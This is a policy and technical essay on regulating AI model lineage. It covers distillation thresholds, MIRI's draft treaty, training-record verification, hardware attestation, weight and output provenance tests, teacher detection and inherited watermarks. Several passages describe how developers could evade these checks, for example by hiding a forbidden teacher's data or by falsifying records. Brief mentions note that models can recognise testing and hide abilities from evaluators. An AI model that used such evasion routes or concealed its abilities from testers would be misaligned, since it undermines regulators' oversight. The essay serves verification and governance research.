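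A minimum threshold looks like the obvious repair. Suppose the rule ignored data ancestors that wrote less than 1% of a model's training text. In the last section's example, C trained on 15 trillion tokens, of which B wrote 100 billion. That is 0.67%, so C would be exempt. Now suppose that E trains on a recent crawl in which 24% of pages contain AI text, that AI wrote half the text on those pages, and that models like B wrote a tenth of that. The last two figures are guesses, but they give

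0.24 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.2%

so E would be forbidden. The threshold would exempt the deliberate copy and forbid the accidental one.

Lowering the threshold makes this worse for E and doesn't reliably catch C, because a small amount of well-chosen text can have a large effect. Muennighoff and colleagues substantially improved a model's mathematics with only 1,000 examples, and Thinking Machines needed one problem, attempted many times. Whether the developer chose the teacher is a better test than share of text, and under a deliberate-data rule E needs no threshold.

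The rule would still need a limit on generations, or B's descendants would remain illegal forever. New York's original act stopped at one, which is too few because a developer could insert an intermediate student. How quickly B's influence fades is an open question. In the toy experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, a student kept about 95% of its teacher's improvement on familiar problems and about 80% on longer ones. If each later copy lost the same proportion, the fifth generation would have 77% of the improvement on familiar problems and 33% on longer ones. Nobody has shown that losses compound this regularly, but a cut-off at two or three generations would probably let through much of what the rule was meant to stop.

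### Weak students and safer students

Many students of a powerful teacher are harmless. The smallest model that DeepSeek trained on its reasoning examples has 1.5 billion parameters, and forbidding it would protect nobody. The rule could exempt students below some size or level of tested ability. It would still be wise to record which models an exempt student was trained from, because a developer could train it further or use it to teach a larger model.

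The objection that distillation can make models safer is harder to answer. Redwood Research hopes that developers could leave a powerful model's bad aims behind by copying only its good work, and Lee and colleagues showed that a student with fresh weights can lack abilities that remain hidden in its teacher. A deliberate-data rule would forbid these students too. Regulators could allow exceptions for them, but nearly every developer would then describe its distillation as a safety measure. An exception would therefore have to depend on evidence, such as tests showing that the student lacks something dangerous that the teacher has. Even then, it would mostly matter for powerful models that already exist, because nobody needs a safer copy of B if the rule prevents anyone from training B.

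European regulators have considered requiring less assessment of a model if it is derived from one that has already been assessed. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, describes such a rule in the third draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers. A company that had assessed a powerful model would not have to repeat the work for a "safely derived" one, made by distillation, fine-tuning or several other methods. The derived model had to score no higher than the original on leading tests of general ability, and the company had to have no reason to expect new dangers. The submission proposed letting the derived model score higher in a minority of categories.

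This is sensible if the original model is acceptable. The example rule requires the reverse, because it targets B's training. But both approaches require a developer to know and disclose what a model descends from, so the same records could serve either purpose.

### The argument about synthetic data

The submission also asked the European Commission to drop its requirement to count the computation that goes into synthetic data. It argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset, so this computation has no direct connection with the data in the final training mixture, and that developers can't isolate the computation behind the parts they keep. The Commission kept the requirement for synthetic data that isn't public.

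This criticism of computation as a measure of ability has some force. A developer who generates ten times as much text and discards nine tenths of it uses ten times the computation, but the selection may hardly improve the student, as Guha and colleagues found when they filtered for correct answers. But a lineage rule depends on which models wrote the text and how their developers trained them, not on the amount of computation. A company that can't say how many operations went into part of a dataset should still know which model it used to generate that part.

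Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine that a regulated model helps to discover a better design for neural networks, and that its developer uses the design in a new model. They ask whether the new model is "causally downstream" of the old one in a sense that should bring it under the same rules. The graph above has no arrow for this kind of influence. B could write C's training software, choose its settings and debug its hardware without contributing any training text.

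A lineage rule can reasonably cover only weights and training data, because these carry B's particular choices into another network. A good network design, by contrast, would be the same if a person had thought of it. But such a rule does not limit B's help with research, which matters more than its trajectories if the worry is that systems like B will speed up AI development beyond anyone's control.

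### Would it be enough to ban the teacher?

The example rule already forbids anyone from training B, even for internal use. If everyone obeyed, R would be empty and no path could start there. Ancestry matters because R will not be empty. Some teachers will predate the rule, others will come from countries without one, and a few developers may break it in secret.

Existing teachers are the easiest case to tolerate. Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published or trajectories that people have saved. A rule could allow models to learn from text that reward-trained models wrote before a certain date. Students mostly end up somewhat worse than their teachers, so this would let old skills spread without doing much to create new ones. The exception is the filtering loop, which can improve a student beyond its starting point, but a well-drafted rule would already count that loop as outcome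 reward on tasks longer than 100 steps.

Foreign teacher models are a bigger problem. Suppose one country bans long-horizon rewards and a company elsewhere trains B and publishes its weights. Without a lineage rule, companies in the first country can copy B legally, and the ban has only moved the reward training abroad. A lineage rule would forbid the copying, but those companies would then have to do without B's skills while their foreign competitors use them. A country with a large market could reduce this disadvantage by applying the rule to every model sold there, wherever it was trained, much as the EU does with its AI Act. The foreign developer might still refuse to disclose how it trained B.

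### The MIRI draft treaty

The difficulty with foreign teachers is one reason to want an international agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI until it can be done safely, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The agreement, led by the United States and China, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. "Training run" covers any process that adjusts a model's parameters, so the limits would apply equally to imitation and reinforcement learning.

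MIRI's draft agreement sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations on post-training, meaning any training after a model's pretraining. All further training of models that existed before the agreement also counts as post-training. The drafters added this because many powerful models are already public. They think it is too late to stop people using those models but still possible to stop large modifications. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and only MIRI's sets a strict limit on post-training.

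The draft's definitions don't mention distillation, and a teacher's computation doesn't count towards its student's. The thresholds would still stop C, since its 9 × 10^24 operations are nine times the limit, but they might not stop D. If B existed before the agreement and has a trillion parameters, its developer could tune it on about 17 billion tokens before reaching 10^23 operations. That is roughly four times as much text as DeepSeek used for its students, which leaves plenty of room to change how B behaves. The tuning would need approval above 10^22 operations.

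Training small copies would take too little computation to be monitored. DeepSeek trained its 32-billion-parameter student for two or three passes on about 4 billion tokens, using around 2 × 10^21 operations, a fifth of the level at which monitoring begins. DeepSeek's reward-based training of R1 and its predecessor took about a hundred times as much. A limit on computation therefore restricts discovering skills through rewards long before it restricts copying them into an existing model.

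This is less of a failure than it seems, because MIRI's draft is meant to stop anyone from going far beyond today's models, and a student of an existing model rarely does. Someone who objects to long-horizon rewards as such would want a stricter limit, which the draft could provide through its list of approved techniques. Monitored runs may use only techniques on this list, which the agreement's technical body maintains, and that body must get access to all the code and training data. The body could leave outcome rewards on long tasks off the list. Since the draft counts data generation among the methods of AI development, the body could arguably also exclude the use of text from a forbidden teacher. Neither power would apply to runs below 10^22 operations.

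### Rules that don't depend on ancestry

Regulators would not need to trace a model's ancestry if they could judge the finished model. A rule based on capabilities would treat B, C, D and E alike if they could do the same things, and would not cover weak student models. The industry submission to the Commission describes capability tests as the best measure, ahead of computation, and suggests categories that include autonomy, planning and tool use.

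MIRI would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but points out that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. Tests can also miss abilities that supervised tuning has masked, and a model can recognise that it is being tested. Knowing D's ancestry would help testers decide what to look for, so the two approaches work better together than either does alone.

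Osogami's proposed limit on autonomous steps has a practical advantage over many older ideas for limiting an agent's impact. Those ideas require someone to observe the state of the world the agent acts on, whereas the agent's own actions are easy to record. With a limit of 100 steps, all four models could still exist, but none could carry out a 300-step task alone.

The limit would be easier to enforce on a company's servers than on a model that anyone can download and run. Steps are also hard to count, because a single step can start a program that performs thousands of operations. And the limit would make agents much less useful, even on tasks where little can go wrong. The example rule has a similar drawback, but it still allows models to do long tasks if they learned to do them in some other way.

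Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies rather than particular models. The rules might cover companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computation, which they expect would include five to ten American firms. They argue that measures of a single model go out of date quickly. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, outperformed many much larger models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 operations that California was then considering as a threshold.

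Regulating the company works particularly well against laundering within one firm. The rules would cover the hidden teacher, the text it writes and the public student, regardless of which of them had received the rewards. Another natural requirement would be for the company to keep a lineage graph of all its models, since it controls most of the points on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the rules should demand, so the rules could include a limit on long-horizon rewards. But the approach works less well when the teacher and student belong to different companies. A small firm that trains C on a published set of B's trajectories would spend far too little to come under the rules, even if C were as capable as anything the large companies sell.

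## Tracking lineage through training records

Any rule that follows a model's ancestry requires a record of that ancestry. The lineage graph in the previous section was easy to draw because its four models are invented. For a real model, the developer would need to record every training stage, and an inspector would need a way to check that the record is true.

### What a record would contain

A usable record covers the starting weights, the final weights, the data, the code and the training objective. It also identifies the exact version of every model that wrote, scored or selected any of the data, because one name can cover several versions. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, learned from an intermediate version of R1.

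Cryptographic hashes solve that problem. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. If two records contain the same hash, they refer to the same file.

Here are simplified records for the last training stage of B, C and D, with invented hashes cut to four characters. C's developer mixes B's trajectories with ordinary text in a single run.

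| Entry | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 41d0 | Random, from a recorded seed | 9f3a |
| Data | Tasks of 300 steps | File 6b27 | File e410 |
| Objective | Reward for the final outcome | −log p | −log p |
| Models that wrote, scored or selected data | B itself | 9f3a | None |
| Final weights | 9f3a | c85e | 02b7 |

The inspector can trace D to B by looking up D's starting weights, 9f3a. B's record shows that B learned from outcome rewards on 300-step tasks. C started from random weights, so the inspector can't trace it to B the same way. The only entry in C's record that mentions B is the one for models that produced the training data, which C's developer filled in by hand.

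Some entries need more detail than the table has room for. The objective entry needs more than "reinforcement learning", because the example rule depends on what the reward measures and how long the tasks are. The data entry should describe how the developer chose the examples, so that an inspector can spot any filtering by outcome.

Hash matching also fails if D's developer converts B's weights to a more compact number format before tuning them, because the conversion changes the hash. A rule could require developers to record conversions too, and to explain any starting hash that appears in no earlier record. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording models' histories, proposes storing fingerprints of the model itself for cases where hashes are not enough.

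### Bills of materials and signatures

Software companies already list the components of their products in a "software bill of materials", which helps customers find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a list of minimum elements for an AI version that comes fairly close to a lineage record. The list includes hashes of the weights and datasets. A model's description should cover its lineage, including "models used for distillation or finetuning", and the entry on a dataset's origin should explain how the developer created any synthetic data.

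But the general description mentions the teacher only as an example, so a developer could explain how it made synthetic data without naming the model that wrote it. The entry on training suggests naming the reinforcement-learning algorithm, such as PPO. The example rule needs a different detail, because a developer can use PPO to make a chatbot more polite or to train B on 300-step tasks.

The list is voluntary. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026), so a later version could add a field for what the reward depends on. The EU's public training summary, which is mandatory, also lacks this field.

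The G7 list also includes a digital signature. The author of a record signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Developers can sign weights in the same way. A signature on C's weights shows that the file is the one its developer released, but not that the developer described its training truthfully. If false entries carry penalties, the signature shows whom to penalise.

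### Rerunning parts of the training

An inspector could check a record by repeating the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper protocol:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data, joins the hashes to a random number and hashes the result. This produces a seed.
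2. A public program turns the seed into the starting weights and the order in which the model will see the data.
3. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, at regular intervals.
4. The developer gives the inspector a transcript, which consists of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
5. The inspector recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and data order follow from it.
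6. For each segment between two checkpoints, the inspector tests a sample of the data for signs that the model has just trained on it, and looks for odd jumps in the weights.
7. The inspector reruns the suspicious segments, plus a few random ones, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

The seed stops a developer from inventing a training history afterwards. Changing one character of the data changes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the old checkpoints no longer match. C's developer can therefore show that training began from random numbers and not from B's weights.

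The sixth step relies on a quirk of training. A model briefly does better on text it has just seen than on similar text it hasn't. For an item d and the checkpoints before and after a segment, the inspector calculates

jump = (fall in the loss on d) − (average fall in the loss on held-out text)

If the loss on d falls from 3.2 to 2.9 while the loss on held-out text falls from 3.2 to 3.1, the jump is 0.2. One item is weak evidence, but if the model trained on the claimed data, far more than half of the sampled items should have a larger jump than the typical item from elsewhere in the dataset.

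The rerun in the last step won't match the saved weights exactly, because GPUs round numbers in slightly different ways. The inspector therefore divides the distance between the rerun and saved weights by the average distance the weights moved during the segment, and accepts the segment if the result is small enough.

Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The inspector needs four measurements of the loss for each sampled item, and each takes about a third of the compute of a training step, so the total is 4 × 0.01 × ⅓. In the main experiment, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters trained for 18 segments, so rerunning one segment would add 5.6% of the original training compute.

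Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on GPT-2, and parts of it on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. It detected transcripts that spliced two training runs together, and ones that filled the join with invented checkpoints. It also detected when a developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used.

### Undeclared data and reinforcement learning

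Extra data is harder to detect than missing data, because an inspector can't test for text that nobody has declared. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% programming code to one segment, the memory test did not detect it. But the weights had moved suspiciously far, and rerunning the segment exposed the addition. The researchers concede that the protocol would miss a modest amount of data added to only a few segments.

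This is a serious weakness for tracking lineage, since Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and its developer hides B's text in five of them without causing a visible jump in the weights. An inspector who reruns 20 segments at random has about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the five.

The protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces its data as it trains and the developer can't hash that data in advance. An inspector could therefore use the protocol on C and D but not on B, the model that broke the rule. On-policy distillation has the same problem. The protocol suits the filtering loop better, because the developer collects a batch of attempts before training on it and can compute a new seed for each round.

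Later work has improved the rerunning step. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs exactly on ordinary processors, if the inspector knows which GPU the developer used. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training, so inspectors may eventually be able to demand a much closer match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the chips themselves could save occasional snapshots of the weights, which would be harder to fake than checkpoints supplied by the developer. It estimated that this was one to five years away.

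Nobody has shown that such checks would work against a determined cheater. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem how to detect data and code designed to fool a partial rerun.

### Proofs from hardware and from cryptography

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's other software can't read or alter, then use a key built into the chip to sign a statement of what they ran. This is called attestation. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses it to produce something very close to a lineage record for a single training stage. The system hashes the starting model, the data, the settings and the final model, and the processor signs the result.

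They trained GPT-2 from scratch this way and fine-tuned three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA. Keeping the record added at most 5.6% to training time and 2.3% to fine-tuning time. Attestation should also suit reinforcement learning better than a seed does, because the system can hash data as the model produces it, but they did not test this.

All of it ran on one GPU, whereas developers train large models on thousands. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips extend the protected area across several linked GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But *Atlas* left attested training across many machines to future work, as did Chantasantitam and colleagues. For older GPUs that lack a protected area, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) has a trusted processor recompute random samples of the GPU's work.

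The developer usually owns the machine, and Chantasantitam and colleagues did not try to defend against hardware tampering. Under a treaty, the party doing the tampering could be a government. Aaron Scher of MIRI calls this a major security problem for current chips in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on the draft agreement. Tampering is less of a worry for a domestic regulator that can inspect data centres and fine their owners.

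A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted hardware. It lets a developer prove cryptographically that it carried out a computation correctly while revealing nothing else, so the weights and data stay secret. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced such proofs for LoRA fine-tuning of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Checking a proof took less than four seconds.

Producing a proof was much slower. For the slowest model, proving one training step on one example took about 13 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, proving one pass over 1,000 examples would take about nine days of GPU time, and one pass over the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its students would take about 20 years. That rate might be tolerable for a small tuning run like D's, but not for C's 15 trillion tokens.

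*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by proving only how well the finished model scores on text an auditor chooses. The proof takes about two minutes for the operations it covers in a 13-billion-parameter model, however long the training lasted. But it contains no information about how the model acquired its abilities, so it can't help trace lineage.

### The missing origin of the data

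Suppose C's developer removes 9f3a from the entry for models that produced the data and writes "None: our staff wrote the examples". The data file and seed haven't changed, so the hash and the rerun segments still match, and a chip would sign the same statement. Every check passes because the checks only cover the training from the dataset to C, and the lie is about how the dataset was made.

The same lie is much harder for D's developer, because if the developer records a different starting model, rerunning the training from that model will not produce D's weights. Training records can therefore support a rule about weight ancestors far better than one about data ancestors.

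Cryptography alone doesn't establish who wrote a model's training data. *ZKPROV* (2025) lets a developer prove that an answer came from a model trained on an authorised dataset, without revealing the dataset. But whoever authorises the dataset still has to find out who wrote it.

One solution is for the operator to sign the teacher's outputs. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can do this too, by linking the hash of a response to the hashes of the prompt and the model. The processor's statement about a teacher's output can then be linked to its statement about how the developer trained that teacher. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the extra hashing took 27 seconds for one prompt and 28 seconds for a session of 50. Nearly all of that time was spent hashing the weights, so the added time per response would be tiny for a teacher that writes millions of them.

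An attested machine may hold several models, and a fault or an attack could send a request to the wrong one. The same group's *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) notes that existing attestation covers only a machine's initial state, and adds a monitor that tracks which model produced each output. In tests on small classifiers, the monitor roughly doubled the time per request for the larger kind.

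A signature can prove that a particular model wrote a text, but B's text without a signature looks like any other unsigned text. A rule would therefore have to put the burden of proof on C's developer, who could use machine-written text only with a signed statement from a permitted teacher. The developer could still evade this rule by passing B's text off as human-written.

This lie is easy to expose for large datasets. B's 100 billion tokens come to roughly 75 billion words. Someone who writes 1,000 words an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need about 37,500 years to produce them, and no company could produce payroll records for that much work. A thousand examples of 5,000 tokens each would take one person less than two years, which is believable. Small, well-chosen datasets are again the hardest case, and an inspector would need other evidence for them, such as statistical traces of B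 in the text or in C.

### Logs kept by the teacher's operator

B's operator could also keep a log of everything B writes, which a regulator could compare with C's training data. To protect customers, the operator could store hashes of short passages instead of the text. This would catch direct copying but not reworded text.

The regulator would also need to know that the log is complete. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an auditor with the right information can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, including the rounding errors, even on a different type of NVIDIA GPU. These errors depend on the hardware and software, and can depend on what else the chip was processing, so they could help reveal work that the operator left out of the log. A few months earlier, *DiFR* (2025) predicted that auditors would need looser statistical comparisons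 wherever hardware and software vary. Auditors may still need those comparisons when an operator can't supply all the details.

An operator could also run B on chips it hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to account for all large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of chips running for months. Writing C's examples takes far less computing. At the GPU speed assumed earlier for the EU calculation, 2 × 10^23 operations take about 110,000 GPU-hours, or less than five days on 1,000 GPUs. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real figure would be higher, but probably still below that scale.

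### Bought data, open weights and trade secrets

C's developer may not know where its data came from. Many developers buy data, and a seller who promises examples written by experts may have hired contractors who used B without saying so. A rule could require every seller to pass on a record with the dataset, and hold the buyer responsible for text that arrives without one. This would work reasonably well for big suppliers such as DatologyAI, which generate text themselves and know which models they used, but it would be hard on small developers who rely on free datasets whose creators kept no records.

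If B's weights are public, anyone can download B and run it privately, so there is no single operator to sign outputs or keep logs. Records still help with D, because anyone can compute the hash of B's published weights and recognise it in D's record. For C, records depend entirely on the honesty of whoever ran B.

Trade secrets are easier to deal with. The protocol of Choi and colleagues requires the developer to hand over its data, weights and code, which few companies would do willingly. They suggest the developer could instead give the inspector only hashes and load the full files onto an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. B's developer may also want to keep its customers from knowing how it trained B. C's record could then contain only B's hash, while the regulator keeps B's full record and tells customers whether B is a permitted teacher.

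Whether B's operator will help depends on who is copying B. If a rival is extracting B's skills through fake accounts, the operator has good reason to produce its logs. If the operator is training C itself, it writes both records and has no such reason. But a false record then works only if the engineers who generated the data stay silent, since they know which model they ran. Baker and colleagues include staff interviews and whistleblower protection among their verification methods. Neither needs new technology, though both work less well when only a few loyal people know the truth.

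## Detecting lineage from weights and outputs

An inspector who doesn't trust a developer's records can still examine the model itself. Some tests compare its weights with those of a suspected ancestor. Others require only its answers, or a secret key that the suspected teacher's operator holds. Nearly all start from a list of suspected ancestors, so they work best for models the inspector already knows.

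### Comparing weights

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models started from separate random weights. The random starting weights determine which of the thousands of units in each layer ends up doing which job. Unit 17 in one model therefore has no special resemblance to unit 17 in a separately trained model, but it usually does much the same job as unit 17 in a tuned version of the same model.

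The test pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity. If π(i) is the partner of unit i and the layer has h units, the statistic is the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

The correlation equals 1 if every unit has the same number as its partner, and averages 0 if the pairing is random. In a layer of 10,000 units, random pairing rarely moves it more than 0.03 from zero. The test converts each layer's correlation directly into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would produce a correlation at least that high, and then combines the p-values from all the layers.

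Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and then trained on 750 billion more tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. Ordinary supervised tuning uses far fewer tokens, so the test would still detect the link between B and D. Because the p-values are exact, the inspector can also choose the false alarm rate, such as one in a million unrelated pairs.

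A pruned model has fewer units than its parent, so the units can no longer be matched by index. Zhu and colleagues instead pair the units twice, using two different parts of each layer, and check whether the pairings agree. This version of the test has no exact guarantee, but it behaved as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models. A newer tool, *modelDNA* (2026), compares only samples of the weights and perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models in an artificial test population.

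None of this links C to B. Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which tests another way of comparing weights, also labels distilled students as unrelated. That is correct for weights, but a rule about data ancestors needs a different kind of test.

B started from an ordinary pretrained model, so it is also related to every other model tuned from that base, including models that never received a long-horizon reward. Zhu and colleagues' test can't show whether D descends from B or only shares its base. If the base is public, D's developer could say that D was tuned directly from it.

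An inspector with the weights of all three models could compare how far, and in which direction, B and D have each moved from the base. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that separate reinforcement-learning runs change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so a clear overlap would suggest that D went through B. Suppose the later tuning moved the weights five times as far as B's reinforcement learning did, in an unrelated direction. The cosine between the two total changes, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, would be

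1 / √(1 + 5²) ≈ 0.20

With billions of weights, that should stand out. But the inspector would need B's weights, and the developer of a hidden model is unlikely to volunteer them.

### Comparing answers

A customer usually can't see a model's weights, so *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests lineage from outputs alone. It gives a model and its suspected descendant the same short random prompts and measures how often both choose the same next token. It then compares this rate with how often the suspected descendant agrees with several unrelated control models.

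The test reports a link only if a model agrees with its suspected parent more often than with any control, by a statistically significant margin. Suppose D agrees with B, its suspected parent, on 40% of 3,000 prompts, and with the most similar control on 25%. The gap is more than 12 standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

This test found 80% to 90% of the descendants in two collections totaling over 600 models, and 90% to 95% of the links it reported were real. *Witness Overlap* (2026) repeated the test on 176 models. It found 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

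The test's accuracy depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, barely half of the reported links were real in one collection and fewer than a tenth in the other, which included many specialised models. Coding models produce similar outputs whether or not they are related, so the controls have to include coding models. Using more prompts found more descendants but also produced more false links, because the test began to detect faint resemblances between unrelated models.

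Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, get much stronger evidence from the order of the training data. A model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. They measure the rank correlation between the probability a model gives each training text and that text's position in the original training run. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model can show this correlation only by chance.

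The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but testing many texts makes them easy to detect. The p-value was about 10^−8 or lower for all but six of more than 40 tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. The results also strongly suggest that one popular Pythia model was trained on a different version of its dataset from the one its documentation names.

Only someone with the ordered training data can run this test, which in practice means the developer or a regulator that can demand the data. The order of pretraining identifies the base model, which B shares with its siblings, so it can't separate B from them. The method works for any stage with shuffled data, so the order of B's own later training might separate them, if it leaves a strong enough trace.

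Another version of the test needs only text, which could help when C's developer passes off B's writing as human. The tester retrains copies of the suspected source model on the last part of its training data in different orders, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the copies. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001. A thousand examples of 5,000 tokens each would be far more than enough text. However, in experiments with very small models, the test lost its power after the source model was fine-tuned on about 1% as much data as it was pretrained on. B's long post-training could therefore be a problem, unless the tester can repeat the end of that training too.

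### Identifying a teacher

A student model may pick up its teacher's writing habits. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of five open models had taught a small GPT-2 student. Comparing the student's text with each teacher's for similarity did hardly better than guessing.

Sentence structure worked better for identifying the teacher. The researchers labelled each word with its part of speech, found the most common sequences of four labels, and trained a simple classifier to recognise each of the five teachers by them. Given the student's writing, the classifier picked the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for random guessing. This might help an inspector rank possible teachers, but it is much too weak to support an accusation. The classifier also has to pick one of the five, even if the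 real teacher is not among them.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, do far better by adding an earlier version of the student. For a text y by a suspected teacher, let ℓ_S(y) be the student's average −log p per token and ℓ_R(y) the earlier version's. The score is

score = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

Suppose the loss on B's text falls from 0.9 to 0.6 between the two versions, while the loss on another model's text falls only from 0.9 to 0.8. B then scores 0.3 and the other model scores 0.1. Comparing the two versions removes the advantage of teachers whose text is easy for any model to predict.

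Rawat and colleagues trained 19 students of three teachers, and the method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for seven public models that had learned from it: DeepSeek's own six students and a later version of Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 model. In one experiment, the method ranked the right teacher first after the student had trained on only 32 examples. The test may therefore work for small, well-chosen datasets, which are the hardest case to detect from training records.

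Deciding whether a model had any of the suspected teachers is harder, because someone has to choose how large a lead counts as evidence. When Rawat and colleagues set this threshold using other students of the same teachers, they detected 13 of the 19 students and made no false accusations when they removed the real teacher from the list. When they set it without any students of the teacher in question, they still detected 13, but falsely accused another model in 5 of 19 cases. The threshold for a hidden teacher like B would also have to be set without any of its students.

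The method found all 12 students of the two reasoning models and missed only students of one teacher, which doesn't write long reasoning. Most of the signal seems to come from the reasoning, since accuracy for the R1 students fell to zero when the researchers used only R1's final answers. If a developer hides its model's reasoning, an outside inspector would need the operator's help to test whether that model was the teacher. The inspector also needs the student's probabilities and a suitable earlier model as a reference. If C's developer trained C from random weights in a single run that included B's text, the best available reference might be an older or smaller model from the same company.

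All these students learned from one teacher in their last stage of training, but real ancestry is more complicated. The method ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher of QwQ-32B, which Guha and colleagues found to be the best teacher for their own students. If that ranking is right, those students also descend from R1. Rawat and colleagues call the finding preliminary because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

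### Watermarks that students inherit

The operator of a teacher model can watermark its text to make it easier to trace. In one common design, a secret key and the last few tokens select a random part of the vocabulary, called the "green list", and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose its next token from it. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens.

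*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that students pick up a faint version of this preference. Each green list in the study contained a quarter of the vocabulary, so over 225,000 predictions an unaffected student would choose about 56,250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 205. Choosing about 880 more raises the share only from 25% to 25.4%, but is enough for a p-value below 10^−5.

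With access to the student's weights, the test reached that level when only 5% of the student's training examples carried the watermark, even if the tester didn't know which texts the student had trained on. With only the student's answers, it needed about 10%. Further tuning a student on human-written text raised the typical p-value from 10^−15 to 10^−8, which is weaker but still very strong evidence. The test gave false positives, with p-values below 10^−30 for students that had never been trained on watermarked text, until the researchers stopped counting repeated sequences and green tokens that the student could have copied from its prompt.

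Newer watermarks also pass to students. *TextSeal* (2026) found that three kinds reliably survived the distillation of reasoning. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), students that saw only the teacher's scores for their answers, and none of its text, still acquired a detectable mark that remained after further training. Such a mark could help apply a rule that counts a model as an ancestor if it scored the training data.

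In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermarking works* announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that several other major providers were doing the same. These watermarks are meant to help people recognise AI text, so tracing student models would be a side effect. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains that most people can't test for a watermark because AI companies tightly control the detectors and keys. A regulator would need the power to demand a key or make the company run the test.

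Watermarks, like logs, are little help when a company trains C on text from its own hidden model, because the company has no reason to watermark that text. A model like E could also pick up a trace of a watermark by accident as watermarked text spreads across the web. A positive result therefore shows that a student learned from the teacher's text, but not that anyone deliberately chose that teacher.

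### Looking for signs of reinforcement learning

Linking C or D to B helps a regulator only if someone can establish how B's developer trained it. If B's records are missing or false, that depends on whether reinforcement learning leaves a recognisable mark on the weights.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mukherjee and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning leaves a mark in a model's weights. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and at least 68.5% of the weights had not changed, although the training could have changed any of them. They attribute this to the model learning from text it was already likely to write, which requires little adjustment.

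*The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticised an earlier study for using a fixed tolerance to decide whether a weight had changed, because bfloat16, the number format developers commonly use, stores large weights less finely than small ones. In a corrected count, reinforcement learning still left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised tuning typically left 0.6% to 18.8%.

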